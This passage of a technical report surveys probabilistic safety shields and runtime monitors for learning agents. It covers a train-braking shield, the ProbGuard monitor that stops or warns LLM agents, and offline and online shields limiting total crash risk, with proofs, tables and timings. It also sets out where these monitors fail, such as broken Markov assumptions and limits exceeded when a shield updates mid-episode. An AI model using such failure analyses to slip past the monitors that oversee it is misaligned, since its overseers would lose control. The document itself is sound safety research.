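Suppose the full braking command is 1 metre per second squared and the agent knows only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.2. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.5, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.05, the rate rises to 0.9 and the stopping distance falls to 222 metres. The shield can then let the train keep its speed for longer before braking.

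Updating the shield only requires putting new numbers into the formula. A purely offline method would need a separate table for each combination of bounds, or a million tables if each of the three bounds in this example had 100 possible values. The proof also has no time horizon, so it holds for as long as the train runs.

The measurements are noisy, so any bound based on them could be wrong. Feng and colleagues give the shield a safety budget, a total probability of error such as one in a million, and every new bound uses up part of it. With an error probability of 10⁻⁸ per bound, the budget covers 100 bounds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound with that error probability needs a margin of 0.56 when it is based on one measurement. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the margin to 0.056. Once the budget has run out, the shield keeps its existing bounds, so the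 train remains protected but the shield can't become any less strict.

The agent must decide which measurements to use before it sees their values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes many times and keep only the most favorable result. The program also prevents it from reusing a measurement in a later control period.

Feng and colleagues proved that the agent stays safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided that the equations have the right form, the noise follows the stated distribution, and the train starts with enough room to stop. An expert also has to write the formula and sometimes help with the proof by hand, and such a formula is unlikely to exist for a maze with ghosts.

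The method also has trouble with brakes that wear out. The bounds on θ and φ can only become tighter, so a bound that was correct when the brakes were new could later be false. Feng and colleagues start again with loose bounds and a fresh budget whenever an agent moves to a different environment.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Researchers have also applied the idea to agents controlled by large language models. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that was first released as Pro2Guard. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

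The monitor describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Three questions give at most eight states. Before the agent is deployed, a program records it at work and counts how often it moves from each state to each other state. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the model assigns this a probability of 17%. The model is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without choices. At run time, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

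The Markov chain's figure assumes that the agent will go on behaving as it did in the recordings, whereas the risks that most of the earlier shields use assume that it will make the safest choices later. The monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, which the agent may ignore, rather than comparing actions.

Wang and colleagues tested it in simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

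| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the useful work. The warning was a better compromise. It prevented more unsafe behaviour and allowed more useful work than stopping the agent at a threshold of 50%.

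Running the model checker at every decision took 430 milliseconds on average. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the probability for each state in advance and store it, which cut the delay to between 5 and 50 milliseconds, depending on the number of states. Most of the remaining delay must come from something other than the table lookup, because reading a table with at most 32 entries takes almost no time. The remaining delay is short compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

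They also tried the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, where it added about 100 milliseconds. It warned of every violation in the test scenarios. At a threshold of 70%, one warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe drive. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

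The monitor's statistical guarantee requires the agent's next step to depend only on the current answers to the yes-or-no questions. A language-model agent can easily violate this condition, since its earlier instructions and actions remain in its prompt. Wang and colleagues calculate that the full guarantee would also require between 530 and 100,000 recordings for each household task. They used 30 for each, so their results show how well the monitor worked in these tests but carry no formal guarantee. The recordings also describe one particular agent, and a new language model or even a new prompt could change its behaviour enough to make the stored probabilities wrong.

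## Limits on total risk: offline and online construction measured side by side

Most of the probabilistic shields described so far judge each decision separately. A designer may instead want to limit the risk of a whole run, for example by requiring that at most one run in five ends in a crash. Heck and colleagues build shields for this requirement offline and online, and measure both. They set no horizon, so in this section "risk" means the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

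### Why a threshold at each step isn't enough

Their first example is like a delivery route with three stretches. On each of the first two, a robot can take a detour with no risk or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The last stretch has a 10% chance of a crash and no alternative.

| Shortcuts taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

If the limit is 20%, the robot may take either shortcut but not both.

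At the start, the shortcut has a risk of 19%, because the robot still has to cover the last stretch, and the detour has a risk of 10%. A relative threshold allows the shortcut if δ × 19% is at most 10%, so δ can be at most about 0.53. If the robot gets through, the risks on the second stretch are the same, so the shield makes the same decision. The robot may therefore take both shortcuts, as with δ = 0.5, or neither, as with δ = 0.6, but no value of δ allows exactly one. An absolute threshold of 20% also allows both, since each shortcut has a risk of 19% when the robot reaches it.

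Neither rule counts the risk the robot has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar example and deliberately leaves out past risk, because a shield that counts it blocks actions over dangers the agent has already survived. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues also leaves it out, to keep the computation tractable.

The limit applies to all runs, including those that have already ended in a crash, even though the first shortcut no longer endangers a robot that has reached the second stretch. If 1,000 robots take both shortcuts, 100 crash on the first stretch, 90 on the second and 81 on the third. The total is 271 crashes, but the designer accepted only 200. After the first 100 crashes, the shield can stay within the limit only by restricting the surviving robots.

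Even in a single decision, a relative threshold can allow an action whose risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and two actions carry risks of 10% and 14%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both. A relative threshold can also block an action that is within the limit, as with the robot in the side bay. Heck and colleagues show that both kinds of failure can occur for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

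### Two rooms and a coin toss

Heck and colleagues prove that for some models, no shield can keep the total risk within the limit and otherwise leave the agent alone.

In their example, a fair coin sends the agent into the left or the right room. Each room offers a safe action and a risky one, and the risky one always ends in a crash. The limit on the total risk of a crash is 50%.

| Where the agent would take the risky action | Total risk | Within the limit? |
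|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | yes |
| Left room only | 50% | yes |
| Right room only | 50% | yes |
| Both rooms | 100% | no |

A safe shield must keep the total risk within 50% whatever the agent would do. A maximally permissive shield must never interfere with an agent whose own total risk is within 50%. Suppose a shield meets both requirements, and the agent would take the risky action in both rooms.

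If this agent enters the left room and proposes the risky action, the shield can block it or allow it. Suppose the shield blocks it. An agent that would take the risky action only in the left room looks the same up to this point, so the shield blocks that agent too. But that agent is within the limit, so the shield isn't maximally permissive.

Suppose instead that the shield allows the action. It must then block the risky action in the right room, or the total risk would be 100%. But then it also blocks the agent that would take the risky action only in the right room, and that agent stays within the limit too, so the shield fails in both cases.

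The proof covers other limits if another random step comes before the coin toss. For a limit of 10%, that step could cause a crash 5% of the time, lead to the coin toss 10% of the time, and otherwise end the run safely. The total risk is then 5% plus a tenth of the risk in the rooms, so it is at most 10% exactly when the risk in the rooms is at most 50%.

The problem disappears when the limit is zero. An agent that would take the risky action in even one room then exceeds the limit, so the shield can block the action in both rooms without interfering with any safe agent. This is why the shields without probabilities at the start of this report could be both safe and maximally permissive.

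The theorem doesn't depend on when or how fast the shield computes. An offline shield with a perfect table and an online shield with unlimited time both lack information about what the agent would have done in the other room.

### Getting the missing information from the agent

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent supply that information. Their shield keeps a budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still use up. With every action, the agent also has to declare how much budget it wants in each possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if the average, weighted by the probabilities of those states, is no more than the current budget. (Their shield uses the worst case over a set of possible probabilities, but the coin here is known to be fair.)

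Before the coin toss, the budget is 50%. An agent that wants to take the risky action in the left room declares 100% for that room and 0% for the other, which averages 50%. An agent that wants to take it in the other room declares the reverse. The shield can then accept either plan but never both, so it is safe and still allows every safe policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which is about shields that receive only the agent's choice of action. However, the agent must learn to divide the budget well in addition to learning its task. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had earlier obtained a strict limit on total risk for models with known probabilities, also by adding information to the state.

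*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead gives each time step its own risk threshold, and the thresholds add up to no more than the total limit. If a proposed action, followed by a backup policy, would exceed the threshold for that step, the backup policy acts instead. For example, a limit of 5% over 100 steps could give each step 0.05%. The agent doesn't have to declare anything, but an equal division is strict because it rules out a single action with a risk of 3%, even if the agent takes no other risks.

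### Assuming the best or the worst about the other room

A shield that gets no declaration has to assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues first try the two extremes.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the observed path, weighted by the probability of reaching each point, and allows only the safest actions if a choice would take the total over the limit. In the left room, the risky action adds 50% × 100% = 50%, so the shield allows it, and the calculation is the same in the right room. The shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it also allows an agent to take the risky action in both rooms, for a total risk of 100%.

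The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. In the left room, it assumes that the agent would have crashed in the right one, which uses up the whole 50%, so it blocks the risky action. It does the same in the right room. The total risk is then zero, even though the designer was willing to accept some.

In the experiments, the pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like what Heck and colleagues call the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions in every state. The optimistic shield did very badly with an agent that acted at random. In one setting with a 1% limit, the agent crashed in 78% of simulated runs and the shield blocked almost no actions. The weighting caused this, because after a dozen random moves the agent is on a path that had only a tiny probability of occurring, so even a certain crash adds almost nothing to the total.

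### Adding one choice at a time

Heck and colleagues recommend a construction between these extremes. It uses choices that an agent has proposed, each stored with the whole history that led to it.

1. Start with the classical shield.
2. Take one stored choice and provisionally allow it after that history.
3. Compute the highest total risk that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield.
4. If this is within the limit, keep the addition. Otherwise discard it, and go on to the next choice.

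The third step repeats the backward recursion, but at each stored history it takes the riskiest allowed choice instead of the safest. Where the stored histories end, the shield allows only the safest actions, so the recursion can use the lowest risk of the state reached there.

On the delivery route, with a limit of 20%, the construction might go like this.

| Choice considered | Highest total risk | Decision |
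|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | – |
| First shortcut | 19% | keep |
| Second shortcut, after taking the first | 27.1% | discard |
| Second shortcut, after avoiding the first | 19% | keep |

The finished shield allows either shortcut but not both, which no step-by-step threshold could do. The last addition doesn't raise the highest risk, because the robot itself decides whether to take the first shortcut and can't take both. In the two rooms, chance decides which room the agent enters, so the risks add up. If the shield first adds the risky action in the left room, the highest risk is 50%. Adding the risky action in the right room too would raise it to 100%, so the shield discards that action.

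With the stored choices in the opposite order, the shield would allow the risky action only in the right room. Neither result is maximally permissive, but Heck and colleagues call both saturated, meaning that the shield can't allow any further policy without exceeding the limit. They prove that a saturated shield exists for every model and limit, and that their construction approaches one, though it may not reach it in finite time. Because the order matters, useless risks early in the data can leave too little allowance for a useful one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early choices with another shield.

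They also test a memoryless version, which allows or blocks a choice in a state regardless of the history. On the delivery route, it would have to choose one of the two shortcuts for all robots. But it learns faster, because what it learns from seeing a choice once applies to every path to that state.

### Offline from a log, online between episodes

The offline version takes its stored choices from a log of the agent's past behaviour. The online version starts with no data and collects choices while it runs. During the first episode it allows only the safest actions, but records the choices the agent proposes. When the episode ends, it considers adding those choices to the shield one by one, then uses the enlarged shield for the next episode. The shield can therefore allow a risky choice no earlier than the episode after the agent first proposes it.

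Unlike the Snake shield, both versions need the lowest risk of every state, which Heck and colleagues compute in advance. The online version adds the record of allowed choices during the run, so in this report's terms it is an offline shield that is repeatedly extended.

The limit also applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 1%, an agent that takes the full risk allowed in every episode has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 100 episodes.

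### Why the update has to wait

Considering a choice as soon as the agent proposes it means the agent doesn't have to wait until the next episode, but Heck and colleagues prove with the same two rooms that this can break the limit.

With the classical shield, the agent that would choose the risky action in both rooms has a total risk of 100%. If the coin sends the agent left, it proposes the risky action there. The shield checks the addition, calculates a highest total risk of 50%, and allows the action at once, so the agent crashes. If the coin sends the agent right, the shield again starts without any additions, calculates 50%, and allows the action, so the agent crashes there too.

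Each enlarged shield would have kept the limit if it had been in force from the start of the episode, but the coin toss determines which one the agent gets. If the shield adds actions only after the episode ends, the next coin toss can't affect what it allows. Once it has added the risky action in the left room, it blocks the one in the right room in every later episode.

A shield can still compute its answers during an episode, provided that the rule it applies was fixed before the episode began and keeps the total risk within the limit. It must not revise that rule in response to the states the agent happens to reach. Doing so would cause the same problem even if the shield calculated faster or looked further ahead.

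### Thirty-six combinations

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models:

- a 5 × 3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit, with 15 states
- a power manager that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, with 797 states
- a delivery drone on a 13 × 8 grid, with 1,859 states
- a delivery drone on a 21 × 15 grid, with about 87,000 states

The drones have to avoid obstacles and a zone where they can crash into other drones. Each model had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. Each model also had three risk limits between 1% and 20%, which gives 36 combinations of model, agent and limit. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps, and the offline shields used logs of a million steps.

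In all four models, some policy has no risk, so the relative threshold allowed no risk at any value of δ. Heck and colleagues also tried a threshold on the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk available. This second threshold usually behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield, and its total risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations.

The next table shows the share of the greedy agent's choices that each shield allowed with a limit of 20%.

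| Model | Classical | Difference threshold | Offline | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2% | 74% | 97% | 94% | 74% |
| Power manager | 77% | 100% (over limit) | 91% | 87% | 92% |
| Smaller drone grid | 21% | 100% (over limit) | 66% | 54% | 24% |
| Larger drone grid | 16% | 92% | 74% | 73% | 16% |

The offline and online shields stayed within the limit and were far more permissive than the classical one. On the larger grid, the difference threshold also stayed within the limit, with a total risk of 14%, and was more permissive than either of them. But it doesn't guarantee that the risk will stay within the limit, so a designer would have to check every agent to find out where it works.

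Across all 36 combinations, the online shields allowed on average about one percentage point less than the offline ones. The largest gap was 12 points, on the smaller drone grid, and no other was above 5. Part of the gap probably arises because the offline shield had a million steps of data before measurement began, while the online shield's results include the early episodes in which it allowed very little.

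The measured risks of the offline and online shields aren't quite comparable. Heck and colleagues computed the risk of the offline shields exactly, by model checking. An online shield keeps changing, so they estimated its risk from three simulations of a million steps each. Episodes were limited to 50 steps, so the simulations can miss later accidents. In the power manager, for example, the optimistic shield blocked practically nothing, yet the random agent's simulated risk with it was 3%, while its exact risk without a shield was 13%. The main evidence that the online shield keeps to its limit is therefore the proof.

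### Speed and memory

The speeds below are in shield queries per second on one processor core and include the time to simulate the environment. The memory figures exclude the simulator. All figures are for the greedy agent with a limit of 20%.

| Model | Classical, per second | Offline, per second | Online, per second | Offline, memory | Online, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2,700 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 40 MB | 72 MB |
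| Power manager | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 391 MB | 362 MB |
| Smaller drone grid | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 | 228 MB | 432 MB |
| Larger drone grid | 2,200 | 1,800 | 900 | 126 MB | 99 MB |

Both constructed shields are slower than the classical one because they solve a small optimisation problem at each query. The agent may choose at random between actions, so the shield has to check whether the agent's probabilities are a mixture of choices already allowed. The online shield also has to update itself.

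Much of the measured time is simulation, so the differences between shields are more informative than the rates. On the smaller drone grid, a million queries took 377 seconds with the classical shield, 608 with the offline one and 1,471 with the online one. The offline shield added about 0.2 milliseconds per query to the classical shield's time, and the online shield added about 1.1. A million queries make at least 20,000 episodes, so the online shield took at most 43 milliseconds more per episode than the offline one, on average. Updates take effect only between episodes, so a robot could do this work without a deadline while it isn't moving.

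Longer episodes slow the online shield down. On the smaller drone grid it handled 2,200 queries a second with 10-step episodes, 700 with 50 steps and 300 with 200 steps. Even at the slowest rate, each query took less than 4 milliseconds. But the time per query grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode, so the total time per episode grows roughly with the square of the length. The total was about 5 milliseconds for 10 steps and about 0.7 seconds for 200. If that growth continued, a 2,000-step episode would take over a minute.

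Running for longer with the same episode length instead raised the rate on the same grid, from 500 queries a second at 63,000 steps to 800 at 2 million. The rate rose because the shield blocked fewer new choices and had fewer updates to make.

The online shield stores histories, and their number depends on what the agent does, so its memory use didn't rise with the number of states. It needed more than four times as much memory for the smaller drone grid as for the larger one. In the worst case, memory use grows in proportion to the number of queries. A robot that makes one decision a second makes about 31 million a year, which could take up to 14 GB at the smaller grid's rate.

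### From 87,000 states to a warehouse

Small models suit this kind of study because model checking can give the exact risk of a shielded agent, so the failures of the step-by-step thresholds can't be due to unlucky runs. The two-room example is also relevant to larger systems, since a warehouse model with billions of states can contain the same kind of choice. But some large models may not contain one, and the loss may be too small to notice in those that do.

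The computing times carry over less well. At the speed that Heck and colleagues reached on their largest model, finding the lowest risks for the 10¹² states of the Pac-Man model could take about four months. The local calculations of Jansen and colleagues avoid this long computation, but they look only ten steps ahead, so they can't give the lowest risk over unlimited time. An upper bound on that risk may be enough, because the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accepts any estimate that is never too low and passes a consistency check at every state. A designer could therefore accept a less permissive shield in exchange for a faster calculation, but would still need such an estimate for every state the shield covers.

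Histories are probably a bigger obstacle for a crowded warehouse, because the construction can allow a risky choice only after a history it has seen, and long histories rarely repeat. The problem already appears on the smaller drone grid. After a million steps of the random agent, the offline shield allowed 72% of its choices, the same share as the classical shield. The memoryless version allowed 81% with the 20% limit, because it needed only the state to recur.

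Other robots would have the same effect as the agent's own random moves. If one robot chooses between two corridors ten times during an episode, it can produce 1,024 different histories even if the agent always does the same thing. Four such robots can produce about a trillion. An online shield that at first allows only the safest actions might then stay almost that strict. Heck and colleagues propose a compromise in which the shield stores only the last few steps, but they leave testing it to future work.

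The agents in these experiments also had fixed policies. An agent that is still learning keeps proposing new choices, so an old log may describe behaviour it has since given up. The online version could at least keep collecting data, but the experiments don't show how quickly it would adjust to the agent's changes.
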